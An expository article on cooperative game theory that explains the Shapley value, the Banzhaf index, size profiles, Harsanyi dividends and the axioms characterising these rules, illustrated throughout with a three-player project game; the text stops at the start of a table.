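# The Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and their parameterised variants

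## Cooperative games and what it means to contribute

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the result. Non-cooperative game theory models the moves of individual players, and its predictions can change a great deal with small details of the interaction, as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*. The cooperative approach leaves out the moves and starts from a list of what each possible group could obtain, which the theorist uses to derive a payoff, or a score, for each member.

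Two rules for measuring each player's contribution are much better known than the rest. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed the Shapley value in 1953. The Banzhaf index is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who used it in the 1960s to study voting systems. Economists and political scientists have used such rules to share out profits and costs and to judge whether voting arrangements are fair. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have more recently used them to explain the outputs of AI systems, treating a model's inputs as the players.

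### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives a number v(S), the worth of S, for every subset S of the players. Any subset counts as a coalition, including one player alone, all n of them (the grand coalition) and the empty set, whose worth is 0 by convention. Writing down a game therefore takes eight numbers for three players and more than a million for twenty.

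The meaning of v(S) depends on the application. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, read it as the amount that the members of S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. This reading requires that the players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely, which in practice means money. It also requires that the worst threats outsiders could make against S would do the outsiders almost no harm. Otherwise they would probably hold back, and v(S) would understate what S can get. Naudot and colleagues deliberately leave the interpretation open and define v(S) only as the outcome when exactly the players in S take part. This looser reading is enough when the players are a model's input features, because threats play no role there.

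A small project, used here as a test case, is worth 12 if it goes ahead. It needs its lead, A, and at least one of two helpers, B and C. A second helper adds no further value.

| Coalition | empty | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Shapley's 1967 paper describes the same game in two other settings. The first is a glove market, where each trader owns one right or one left glove and a matching pair sells for one dollar. With one right glove and two left gloves, each coalition is worth one twelfth of the corresponding coalition in the project. The second has a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who supply the labour. It matches the project if the crop is worth 12 with either one or two labourers.

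### Two obvious measures, and why they fail

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the value i adds by joining, v(S with i) minus v(S). A adds 12 to B, to C, and to B and C together, but nothing to the empty coalition. B and C each add 12 to A alone and nothing to any other coalition.

Most people would probably judge somebody's contribution by imagining the project without that person. The leave-one-out value does this by computing v(N) minus v(N without i), the loss if only player i were absent. It is also called counterfactual impact when used to measure what one person's participation achieved. In the project, A scores 12 and each helper scores 0. The zeros are hard to accept, because the project fails if both helpers stay away. A null player, who never changes the worth of any coalition, would also score 0, so the leave-one-out value does not distinguish B, who raises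 the worth from 0 to 12 by joining A, from somebody who could not help at all.

The cause is redundancy, since each helper can cover for the other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in teams of AI agents where each agent has a clone. If any one agent is removed, its clone can still do the same work, so the agent's score drops to zero. If A had a deputy who could take over as lead, the project would still be worth 12, and all four people would have a leave-one-out value of 0.

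Leave-one-out is still an odd measure of who contributed to the pair, but it is not absurd for every purpose. Shapley remarks that in the glove market a competitive price system would push the price of the oversupplied glove to zero, so the owners of the two left gloves would get exactly what leave-one-out gives them.

Each player's worth alone is no use here, because it is 0 for everyone, including A, even though the project is worth 12. A player's worth alone is their marginal contribution to the empty coalition, and their leave-one-out value is their marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other players. Each measure therefore depends on only one coalition, either the smallest or the largest that the player can join. B and C contribute only when one of them joins A while the other is absent, and neither measure includes that case.

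### The size profile

A natural repair is to look at every coalition a player could join and to sort them by size. For player i and a number c of other players, let z_i(c) be the average of i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of exactly c others:

z_i(c) = [sum of v(S with i) − v(S) over all S of size c without i] ÷ [number of such S]

The list z_i(0), z_i(1), ..., z_i(n−1) is the player's size profile. For the project it looks like this:

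| Others already present | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The 6 for B is an average over two possible partners, since B adds 12 if the partner is A and nothing if it is C. Shapley's landlord has an even simpler profile. The landlord adds to a group of c peasants the whole crop they can bring in, so the profile is the production curve.

The shape of a player's profile reflects the kind of game. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that no player's profile ever rises in games with diminishing returns, where a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The proof matches each coalition of size c with the coalitions of size c+1 that contain it. The player adds at least as much to the smaller coalition in every pair, and because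 the matching covers all coalitions of each size evenly, the inequality also holds for the averages. In games with increasing returns, called convex games, the same matching works in reverse and profiles never fall. The project belongs to neither class. A's profile rises because a lead and a helper complement each other, while a helper's profile rises and then falls because the helpers are substitutes.

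Most of the well-known rules reduce the profile to one number by taking a weighted average of its entries. Han and colleagues write such a rule as α_0·z_i(0) + α_1·z_i(1) + ... + α_(n−1)·z_i(n−1), where the size weights α_c are non-negative and add up to 1. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes such a rule probabilistically, as the player's expected average contribution at a coalition size drawn at random from a chosen distribution. With three players, the size weights are as follows.

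| Rule | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The flat Shapley weights give A 8 and each helper 2. They are flat across coalition sizes, which is easy to confuse with giving every coalition the same weight. B can join the empty coalition, two coalitions of one player and one coalition of two. The Shapley value gives each size a third of the total weight, so each coalition of one player gets a sixth. The Banzhaf value gives each coalition a quarter, so the two coalitions of one player together get half.

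How much the choice of weights matters depends on the profile. In a three-player game from Han and colleagues, one player has the profile (3, 2, 1), and that player's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 2. They are equal because any weights that are symmetric around the middle size give the middle entry when the profile falls in a straight line. Leave-one-out puts all its weight at one end and would give 1. A's profile of (0, 12, 12) does not fall in a straight line, so different symmetric weights give different values.

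Averaging also loses information, since B's profile does not show that A is the only partner who matters. A player who added 6 to any single partner and nothing otherwise would have the same profile, (0, 6, 0), so every rule that weights coalitions by size alone must give both players the same number.

### Simple games

Many applications need only two levels of worth. In a simple game, every coalition is worth 1 (it wins) or 0 (it loses), and adding players never turns a win into a loss. *Simple Games* (Shapley, 1954) characterised these as games in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". Voting bodies are the standard example. Dividing the project's coalition worths by 12 also gives a simple game, equivalent to a committee in which A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three.

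In a simple game, a player's marginal contribution is 1 when the player turns a losing coalition into a winning one and 0 otherwise, so each entry in the size profile is the share of coalitions of that size for which the player is decisive. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a bill, one party has 35 seats and five small parties have 13 each. The large party wins with any two small ones, and four small parties can win without it. The large party is therefore decisive exactly when two or three small parties have already joined, and its profile is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). A small party is decisive when it joins the large party and one other small party, which make up 4 of the 10 possible coalitions of two, or when it joins three other small parties, which make up 4 of the 10 coalitions of three. Its profile is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0).

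### Unanimity games and dividends

A second way to take a game apart is by who has to be present. The unanimity game [T] is worth 1 when every member of a fixed set T is present and 0 otherwise. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982), Young calls such games primitive. Any game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient of [T] is called the dividend of T, a term from the economist John Harsanyi. It can be thought of as the surplus T produces by acting together, after subtracting what its smaller subsets already produce.

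Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, sets out the recipe. The dividend of a single player is that player's worth alone. For each larger set, take its worth and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. In the project A, B and C each have a dividend of 0. The pair A and B gets 12 − 0 − 0 = 12, and so does the pair A and C. The pair B and C gets 0. For all three players together, the worth of 12 minus the two pair dividends of 12 leaves −12. So:

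v = 12[AB] + 12[AC] − 12[ABC]

A and B can produce 12, and so can A and C, but all three together still produce only 12, so the last term subtracts the second 12. Dehez also gives a lemma that explains the missing terms. One player is necessary for another if the second adds nothing to any set without the first. Every set that contains the second player but not the first then has a dividend of 0. A is necessary for both helpers, so no set without A appears in the sum.

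Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026), in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, interpret a positive dividend for a pair of players as synergy, a negative one as redundancy and zero as independence. On that reading B and C would be independent, because neither helper produces anything without A. But they are perfect substitutes, and their redundancy shows up only in the three-player dividend, so an analyst who checked only pairs would miss it.

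Dividends let us work out what a rule assigns to players in any game from what it assigns in each unanimity game, provided the rule is additive. A rule is additive if the amount it assigns a player in a sum of games is the sum of the amounts it assigns that player in the separate games. Unanimity games are easy to analyse because the members of T are all indispensable and all other players are irrelevant.

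### Three questions for one number

People use these numbers for quite different purposes, and it helps to separate them before comparing rules. One purpose is to divide a payoff, so the shares must add up to the amount available. If a project brings in 12, someone has to cover the gap when the shares total 15, and someone keeps the rest when they total 9. The aim may be to predict the split that bargaining would produce or to recommend a fair one. Serrano treats the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation.

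Another job is to measure how likely a player is to be decisive. If A and B go ahead without C, both are decisive, because either could sink the project by leaving. If all three take part, only A is. Because the number of decisive players varies between coalitions, the players' chances of being decisive need not add up to 1 or any other fixed total. For voting bodies, Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, distinguish a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes (I-power) from the voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide (P-power). In a history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) argue that earlier writers confused the two and treated influence as though it were money that could change hands.

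The Shapley value began as a share of a prize, but it can also be the probability of deciding an outcome, even though the two concepts are distinct. Suppose voters declare themselves for or against a proposal one after another, with every order equally likely. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) shows that a voter's Shapley value can be the probability of being pivotal in this roll call, meaning that their vote secures the majority or makes it impossible. The votes may depend on each other, but they must be exchangeable, which roughly means that the voters' identities make no difference to the probabilities. Knowing that somebody used the Shapley value therefore does not settle which of the two concepts they meant to measure.

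Credit depends on what actually happened. Suppose B did the work and C was on call but never came in. The eight coalitions have the same worths as if C had done the work instead, and B and C have identical marginal contributions throughout, so any rule that uses only those contributions gives them equal numbers. Crediting B over C requires a fact that the game does not contain, or a different game without C. If both helpers came in and split the work, equal numbers seem right, but how large they should be remains open. Zero each is correct if credit means the difference that one person made given what the others did, and giving the helpers more requires a different account of credit.

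## The Shapley value and the axioms that single it out

Shapley introduced the value in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Anyone deciding whether to enter a game needs some idea of what taking part is worth, and Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, quote Shapley's view that being able to evaluate games is "of critical importance". Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. It is a priori because the calculation uses only the worths of the coalitions, not how the players bargain or which coalition forms.

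### Orders of arrival

Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each receives the marginal contribution they make to the players already inside. What a player receives depends on the order. The Shapley value of player i is the average of what i receives over all n! orders. Shapley writes this as i's expected marginal contribution to the players who come before i when every order is equally likely.

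The project has six orders.

| Order of arrival | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In every order, the player whose arrival makes the project possible receives the whole 12. That player is A in the four orders where a helper arrives before A, and B only in the order A, B, C.

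Ten players have more than 3.6 million orders, but many of these put the same people ahead of player i. If S is a coalition of s others, its members can arrive in s! different sequences, and the n − s − 1 players who come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! sequences. Player i therefore finds exactly S in the room in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, which gives the subset formula:

φ_i(v) = sum over all S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

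Here φ_i(v) is player i's value in the game v. When B joins A alone, the weight is 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or 1/6, so B's marginal contribution of 12 adds 2 to B's value.

The weight also equals 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size s that i could join, a form that *1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value* (2021) gives as a theorem. Each size therefore has a total weight of 1/n, and the Shapley value is the plain average of the size profile:

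φ_i(v) = [z_i(0) + z_i(1) + ... + z_i(n−1)] ÷ n

In a random order of the three players, player i is equally likely to arrive first, second or last. Given that position, the players ahead of i are equally likely to be any set of the right size. Averaging over the six orders therefore gives the same 8, 2 and 2 as the flat size weights.

The profile of Shapley's landlord is the production curve, so the landlord's value is the curve's average height. Suppose the crop is worth 0, 3 and 12 with no, one and two labourers. The landlord gets 5 and each of the two peasants 3.5. Shapley compares this with a competitive wage, which would pay each labourer the leave-one-out value, the product lost if that labourer left. Here that is 9 each, or 18 in total, which is more than the crop is worth. In the glove market, the competitive price of the oversupplied glove was zero, but with eight right gloves and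 seven left gloves the Shapley value gives each owner of a right glove about 0.34 of a dollar and each owner of a left glove about 0.61. The Shapley value approaches the competitive outcome as the market grows, so the choice of rule matters most there when the traders are few or the two sides are nearly equal.

### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one of several natural procedures, so the choice needs a justification. Shapley gave one by listing properties that a rule ought to have in every game and proving that only one rule has them all. The usual modern form of his list also singles out one rule. Wiese (2010) notes in *Applied cooperative game theory* that a list of axioms can instead contradict itself or allow several rules.

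- Efficiency: the values of all the players add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Null player: if v(S with i) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φ_i(v) = 0.
- Additivity: for any two games v and w with the same players, φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w), where v + w is the game in which each coalition S is worth v(S) + w(S).

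Authors state the axioms differently. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) replaces additivity with linearity, which also requires that doubling every worth doubles every value. The 1953 list had three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because its efficiency axiom already covered null players. That axiom applied to any set T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, and required the values of the players in T to add up to v(T). If i is a null player, both N and N without i are such sets. They have the same worth, so i must get 0.

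The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In any one order of arrival, each player receives the worth of the coalition after joining minus its worth before, so the amounts sum to v(N), and so do their averages over all orders. A null player receives 0 in every order. A player's marginal contribution in v + w is the sum of its marginal contributions in v and in w, so the averages add up as well. For symmetry, suppose i and j are interchangeable in the game. If they swap places in any order, j receives exactly what i received before, so over all the orders they receive the same total.

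### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The proof, which Wiese sets out in full, begins with the simplest games, which are unanimity games [T] multiplied by a number g. Players outside T are null players and get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same amount, and by efficiency these amounts add up to g. Each member of T therefore gets g ÷ |T|, where |T| is the number of players in T. The axioms thus determine every player's payoff in these games, including when g is negative.

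Every game is a sum of such games, with the dividends as the multipliers. Additivity then forces the rule to give each player, in the whole game, the sum of what it gives them in the parts:

φ_i(v) = sum over all T containing i of [dividend of T ÷ |T|]

Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must give this number. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does. For the project, v = 12[AB] + 12[AC] − 12[ABC], and A gets 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, while each helper gets 6 − 4 = 2.

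One might object that this proof relies on games that nobody plays. To fix the values in the project, the rule must also assign values in −12[ABC], a game in which three people together lose 12 and any two of them lose nothing. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to games made by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, where a subgame keeps only the contributions of some of the players. These games still include −12[ABC], which is what remains after subtracting the subgame of A and B and the subgame of A and C from the project. But it is now built from the project's own worths, and the rule no longer has to cover every conceivable game.

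The formula also shows that the Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend equally among its members. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) trace this interpretation to Harsanyi in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*. In the project, A and B split the 12 that they can produce as a pair, and A and C do the same. All three then give back 4 each, because together they produce only 12, not 24.

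A could reasonably object to the last step. The overlap is between B and C, yet A bears a third of the deduction for it. If B and C bore it all, at 6 each, they would get 0 and A would get 12, as under the leave-one-out value. The helpers therefore get something under the Shapley value only because A shares the deduction. Symmetry requires this, since the three players are interchangeable in the game −12[ABC] taken by itself, which does not show which two of them duplicate each other.

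### Removing one axiom at a time

Each axiom excludes rules that somebody might want. Without symmetry, a group could fix one order of arrival, say by seniority, and pay everybody their marginal contribution in that order. The order A, B, C would give B the whole 12. Without the null player axiom, the group could divide v(N) equally, which gives 4 each in the project but would also give a bystander an equal share. Some rules compromise between that axiom and equal division by giving useless players a little. Without efficiency, the leave-one-out value would satisfy the remaining axioms. It happens to total 12 in the project, but it drops to 0 for everybody once A has a deputy.

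The fourth case, dropping additivity, is harder to dismiss. A rule can satisfy the other three axioms by dividing v(N) equally among all players who are not null. Many groups divide credit in roughly this way, with equal shares for everyone who contributed anything. In the project, this rule gives each non-null player 4.

The weakness of splitting the total equally among non-null players appears when two unrelated activities are combined in one game. Suppose A and B earn 12 together in one business and C earns 12 alone in another. If they keep separate accounts, A and B get 6 each and C gets 12. If they merge the accounts, no one is a null player in the combined game, so each gets 8. C loses 4 only because the accounts were merged. Additivity rules this out, and in such a case it is a substantive requirement that most people would probably accept.

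### The case against additivity

Most objections to additivity concern games that do not split cleanly into separate games. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the sum of two games is "not especially meaningful", and the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein described the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) is milder, describing additivity as a desirable technical property that is less appealing as a norm than the other axioms.

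Additivity also excludes rules that have good arguments for them. Béal and colleagues propose a proportional Shapley value, which splits each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to what they can earn alone. Suppose one farmer owns one plot and another owns three plots of identical land. Alone they would harvest 2 and 6, and together they harvest 12. Cooperating adds 4, which the Shapley value splits equally, for totals of 4 and 8. The proportional version splits it 1 to 3, for totals of 3 and 9, so each farmer's share of the harvest is proportional to the land they own. Béal and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of farmers in their model.

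However, unrelated income now affects the split. If each farmer also earns 2 from a side job, their stand-alone worths become 4 and 8, and the smaller farmer's share of the surplus rises from a quarter to a third, even though the harvest has not changed. Whether this is a defect depends on whether a player's stand-alone worth measures their stake in the joint venture, as land does, or is just money unrelated to it.

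Some awkward results do not depend on additivity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* describes a model that multiplies d independent inputs, each with mean zero. Each input gets the same share of the output, 1/d, whatever its own value. The expected output stays at zero until every input is known, so the result is a unanimity game of all the inputs. Equal shares may be unhelpful as an explanation, but symmetry and efficiency already force them in this game, so dropping additivity would not change them.

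In *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, Dubey (2024) defends the Shapley value without relying on sums of games. Dubey proves that any game is equivalent to a set of facilities, each with a fixed cost or benefit that arises once at least one of its assigned users takes part. The project corresponds to three facilities: one worth 12 that only A uses, one worth 12 that B and C use, and one that costs 12 and is used by all three. A alone then has 12 − 12 = 0, as do B and C together, and A with any helper has 12 + 12 − 12 = 12, as required. The obvious way to divide the total is to split each facility's amount equally among its users, which gives A 12 − 4 = 8 and each helper 6 − 4 = 2.

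Dubey reports posing the facilities problem to a group of laypeople, including high school students, actors and politicians, who all gave this answer. The poll was informal, but the answer does seem hard to dispute. Treating each facility separately has the same effect as assuming additivity, and people may accept it more easily in this form than as an axiom about adding games.

But the argument also assumes that the facilities can stand in for the project. Dubey takes this premise from a 1951 working paper in which Shapley stated as "Axiom I" that the value depends only on the worths of the coalitions, however they came about. Anyone who thinks it matters that B did the work while C was on call has to reject this premise, whatever they think about additivity.

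### Young's replacement

Others have avoided the dispute by proving uniqueness without additivity. Young did so in the 1982 working paper and in a 1985 article, using an axiom called strong monotonicity. For two games v and w with the same players, if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, then i's value must be at least as large in v as in w. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. The theorem doesn't need the null player axiom, which follows from the other three. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, efficiency and symmetry give every player 0. A null player in any game has the same marginal contributions as in that game, so strong monotonicity gives it 0 as well.

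The proof needs only a consequence of strong monotonicity, which Wiese calls marginalism: a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same value in both. In the project, B does not belong to the pair AC, so deleting the term 12[AC] leaves B's marginal contributions unchanged, and B gets the same value in the smaller game 12[AB] − 12[ABC]. By the same reasoning, C, who does not belong to AB, gets the same value in that smaller game as in −12[ABC], where symmetry and efficiency give C −4. The smaller game's total is 12 − 12 = 0, so A and B share 4, and because they are interchangeable there, each gets 2. B's value in the project is therefore 2. C's is also 2 for the same reason, and by efficiency A gets the remaining 8.

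The general proof repeats these steps until no terms remain. Young's version is slightly less direct because it stays within superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining. The smaller game above is not superadditive, since A and B do worse when C joins them.

Shapley's axioms imply marginalism. If player i has the same contributions in v and w, then i is a null player in v − w and gets 0 there, so additivity makes i's values in v and w equal. Marginalism alone does not imply additivity and the null player axiom, but it does when combined with efficiency and symmetry. Young judged marginalism much weaker than linearity and the null player axiom together, and "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself".

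Marginalism is also easier to argue about than additivity. It means that a player's pay depends only on what that player adds. The rule that pays all non-null players equally fails this test in the two-business example, because C's separate business raises A's pay from 6 to 8 while A's contributions stay the same. People who believe that a group should share its good luck may think A should get more. They would have to reject marginalism, but they could explain why, whereas most people could not explain why they reject additivity.

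A later variant compares pairs of players instead. *ESENSC* (2026) reviews a result in which efficiency, the null player axiom and differential marginality single out the Shapley value. Differential marginality requires the gap between the values of players i and j to be the same in two games if the gap between their contributions, v(S with i) − v(S with j), is the same in both games for every S that contains neither player. Symmetry and additivity together imply this condition, so the replacement is again no stronger than the axioms it replaces.

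### Balanced contributions

In 1980 the economist Roger Myerson found a characterisation that does not compare unrelated games at all. It looks at what happens when somebody leaves. The axiom of balanced contributions requires that i's value falls by as much when j leaves as j's value falls when i leaves:

φ_i(N) − φ_i(N without j) = φ_j(N) − φ_j(N without i)

Balanced contributions and efficiency together single out the Shapley value. In a one-player game, efficiency gives the player their worth. In a two-player game, each player must gain the same amount from the other's presence, so they split the surplus equally. With three or more players, the values in all the smaller games are already fixed, so balanced contributions fixes the difference between any two players' values, and efficiency fixes the total.

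In the project, A gets 8 when everybody is present and 6 if B leaves, because A and C would then split the 12 equally. B gets 2 when everybody is present and 0 if A leaves. So A and B each lose 2 if the other leaves. B and C would each gain 4 if the other left, going from 2 to 6.

Béal and colleagues give a recursive formula, due to Maschler and Owen, that builds up the Shapley value in the same way. Player i's Shapley value is 1/n times the sum of i's leave-one-out value and i's Shapley values in each game with one other player missing. For A this is (12 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3 = 8, and for B it is (0 + 0 + 6) ÷ 3 = 2. The 6 for B comes from the game without C, which isn't used in B's leave-one-out value.

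Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, describe balanced contributions as a fairness statement, which additivity is not. Wiese illustrates this kind of fairness with a glove market of one left glove and four right gloves. The left glove's owner gets 4/5 of the dollar that a pair is worth, and each of the others gets 1/20. If one right-glove owner withdraws, the left glove's owner falls from 4/5 to 3/4, a loss of 1/20. If the left glove's owner withdraws instead, that right-glove owner also loses 1/20. The two can therefore threaten each other with equal losses, even though their payoffs are very unequal.

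Wiese then applies the axiom to a robbery. The victim can hand over an amount c or refuse. If he refuses, he suffers an injury equivalent to losing i, and the robber suffers a fear of prosecution equivalent to losing f. Balanced contributions make c equal to (i − f) ÷ 2. If i is 10 and f is 4, the victim pays 3, and each side would be 7 worse off if the victim refused. Few people would call this payment fair. The axiom balances the threats in the game but takes them as given, so the fairness of the result depends on the worths assigned to the coalitions.

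The axiom also requires knowing what the remaining players could do without the player j who left. This is clear when a coalition's worth does not depend on how outsiders organise themselves. When it does, as with firms whose profits depend on which of their rivals have formed cartels, there is no longer an obvious way to define the game without j. Casajus and colleagues define it by averaging over the ways in which j could have teamed up with the other outsiders or stayed alone. With that definition, efficiency and balanced contributions again determine a unique rule, which generalises the Shapley value.

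### Efficiency

All these theorems assume efficiency. This is hardly a restriction when the players are dividing 12, but it still assumes that everybody works together and can do no better. If two people earn 10 each on their own but 15 together, because they get in each other's way, the Shapley value gives them 7.5 each, and they would earn more apart. For this reason, Dubey has in mind superadditive games, in which the grand coalition never does worse than its parts would do separately.

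The efficiency axiom is much harder to justify for a measure of influence, because there is no amount to divide. In a committee of three with one vote each, majority rule makes a member decisive when exactly one of the other two is in favour, which is the case for two of the four coalitions the others can form. Under unanimity, a member is decisive only when both others are in favour, which is one coalition in four. Switching from majority rule to unanimity therefore halves the number of situations in which each member can change the outcome. Yet the Shapley value is 1/3 for each member under both rules, and any efficient and symmetric rule must give the same result. That is correct if the three are going to split a prize, but it doesn't reflect how much harder it has become for a member to change the outcome.

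Under one reading of the Shapley value, efficiency (the total of 1) needs no axiom. Exactly one voter is pivotal in the roll call that Kurz and Napel study, so the voters' chances of being pivotal add up to 1. But many decisions have no single pivotal person, as when A and B go ahead with the project without C, and there is no reason to expect a fixed total in those cases.

Without efficiency, the other axioms no longer determine a unique value. With some mild additions, they narrow the choice to the large family of semivalues, and selecting one of these requires another axiom. Wiese's axioms for the Banzhaf value keep symmetry, marginalism and the null player axiom, but replace efficiency with a condition on what two players receive when they merge into one.

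## The Banzhaf index and value

The Banzhaf value uses the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but weights every coalition equally. It began as a measure of influence over votes, and several people invented it independently. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that later writers held the subject back for almost half a century by neglecting the first inventor.

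### One measure, invented three times

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the idea in a 1946 paper on how to share out votes in a world assembly of nations. He assumed that each of the other voters is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. Even a voter with no influence would then be on the winning side half the time. Penrose therefore measured power as the amount by which a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half.

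Penrose added, without proof, that this excess is half the probability ψ that the voter is decisive. This follows because a decisive voter is always on the winning side. Otherwise the other votes have already settled the outcome, and the voter agrees with it half the time. The chance of being on the winning side is therefore ψ + (1 − ψ)/2, or 1/2 + ψ/2. In a 1952 book Penrose doubled his measure, which made it equal to ψ.

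Hardly anyone in the field noticed Penrose's work. John Banzhaf took up the question of voting power in 1965 because the US Supreme Court had recently ruled that citizens' votes should carry equal worth as far as possible, and he doubted that weighted voting could achieve this. He counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome by changing his own vote, and cared mainly about the ratio between two legislators' counts. At first he refused to assume anything about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that, without such an assumption, he had no grounds for counting them all equally. By 1968 Banzhaf treated the combinations as equally likely and replaced the count with the fraction of combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome, which is Penrose's ψ.

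The modern definition of the Banzhaf index, for player i in a simple game with n players, is

ψ_i = (number of coalitions of the other players in which i is decisive) ÷ 2^(n−1)

The Banzhaf index divides the number of coalitions in which a player is decisive by the number of coalitions the other players can form. In the committee version of the project, A is decisive in three of the four coalitions that B and C can form, so A's index is 3/4. B is decisive in only one of the four that A and C can form, so B's index is 1/4, and C's is the same. By Penrose's identity, A is on the winning side 7/8 of the time, and B and C are each on it 5/8 of the time.

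The sociologist James Coleman was the third person to invent the Banzhaf index. He objected to the Shapley–Shubik index, which Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had proposed in 1954 by applying the Shapley value to simple games. Coleman argued that passing a bill does not usually produce spoils for the winners to divide, but commits the whole body to an action with consequences of its own. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968; better-known version 1971), he counted each set of voters once, regardless of the order in which they voted.

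Coleman split a member's influence into two parts. The power to prevent action is the member's chance of being decisive given that the motion passes, and the power to initiate action is the chance of being decisive given that it fails. He also defined the body's power to act as the share of all possible divisions in which a motion passes, which is 3/8 for the project committee.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
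| Power to prevent | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

By changing its vote, A can defeat all three passing divisions but can turn only three of the five failing ones into passes. Weighting these proportions, 1 and 3/5, by the chances of passing and failing gives A's Banzhaf index, 1 × 3/8 + 3/5 × 5/8 = 3/4. Felsenthal and Machover find it puzzling that Coleman never took this step.

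Douglas Rae also partly reinvented the index in 1969, when he studied how often a voter gets the outcome they voted for. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley (1979) pointed out that Rae's measure was the Banzhaf index in another form, and found equivalent theories in fields as far apart as sociology and electrical engineering.

### From votes to any game

Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, credits the extension to all cooperative games to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who defined it in 1975. The Banzhaf value of player i is the plain average of i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of the other players:

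β_i(v) = sum over all S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] ÷ 2^(n−1)

Equivalently, β_i(v) is the average amount that i adds to a coalition when each of the other players joins it independently with probability 1/2. In the project, A adds 0, 12, 12 and 12 to the four possible coalitions, an average of 9. B adds 12 to A alone and nothing to the other three, an average of 3. The same holds for C.

The Banzhaf value of i also equals the average worth of the coalitions that include i minus the average worth of those that do not, so it can be computed without marginal contributions. For B the two averages are 6 and 3, which gives a value of 3. An experimenter who assigned people to the project at random and compared the average results with and without B would be estimating B's Banzhaf value.

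Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, describe this as curve fitting. Suppose we predict every coalition's worth from a constant plus a fixed amount for each member present, choosing the numbers that minimise the total squared error. The fixed amounts are the Banzhaf values. For the project, the best formula is −3, plus 9 if A is present and 3 for each helper. The fit is rough, since the formula predicts 6 for A alone, who is really worth 0. Because the Banzhaf values are slopes, they need not add up to the worth of the grand coalition.

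The size weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for three players follow from a general formula. Player i could join 2^(n−1) coalitions, and the binomial coefficient "n − 1 choose c" counts those with exactly c members, so the weight of size c is that coefficient divided by 2^(n−1). The weights for eleven players are as follows, where sizes 6 to 10 have the same weights as sizes 4 to 0, respectively.

| Others already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
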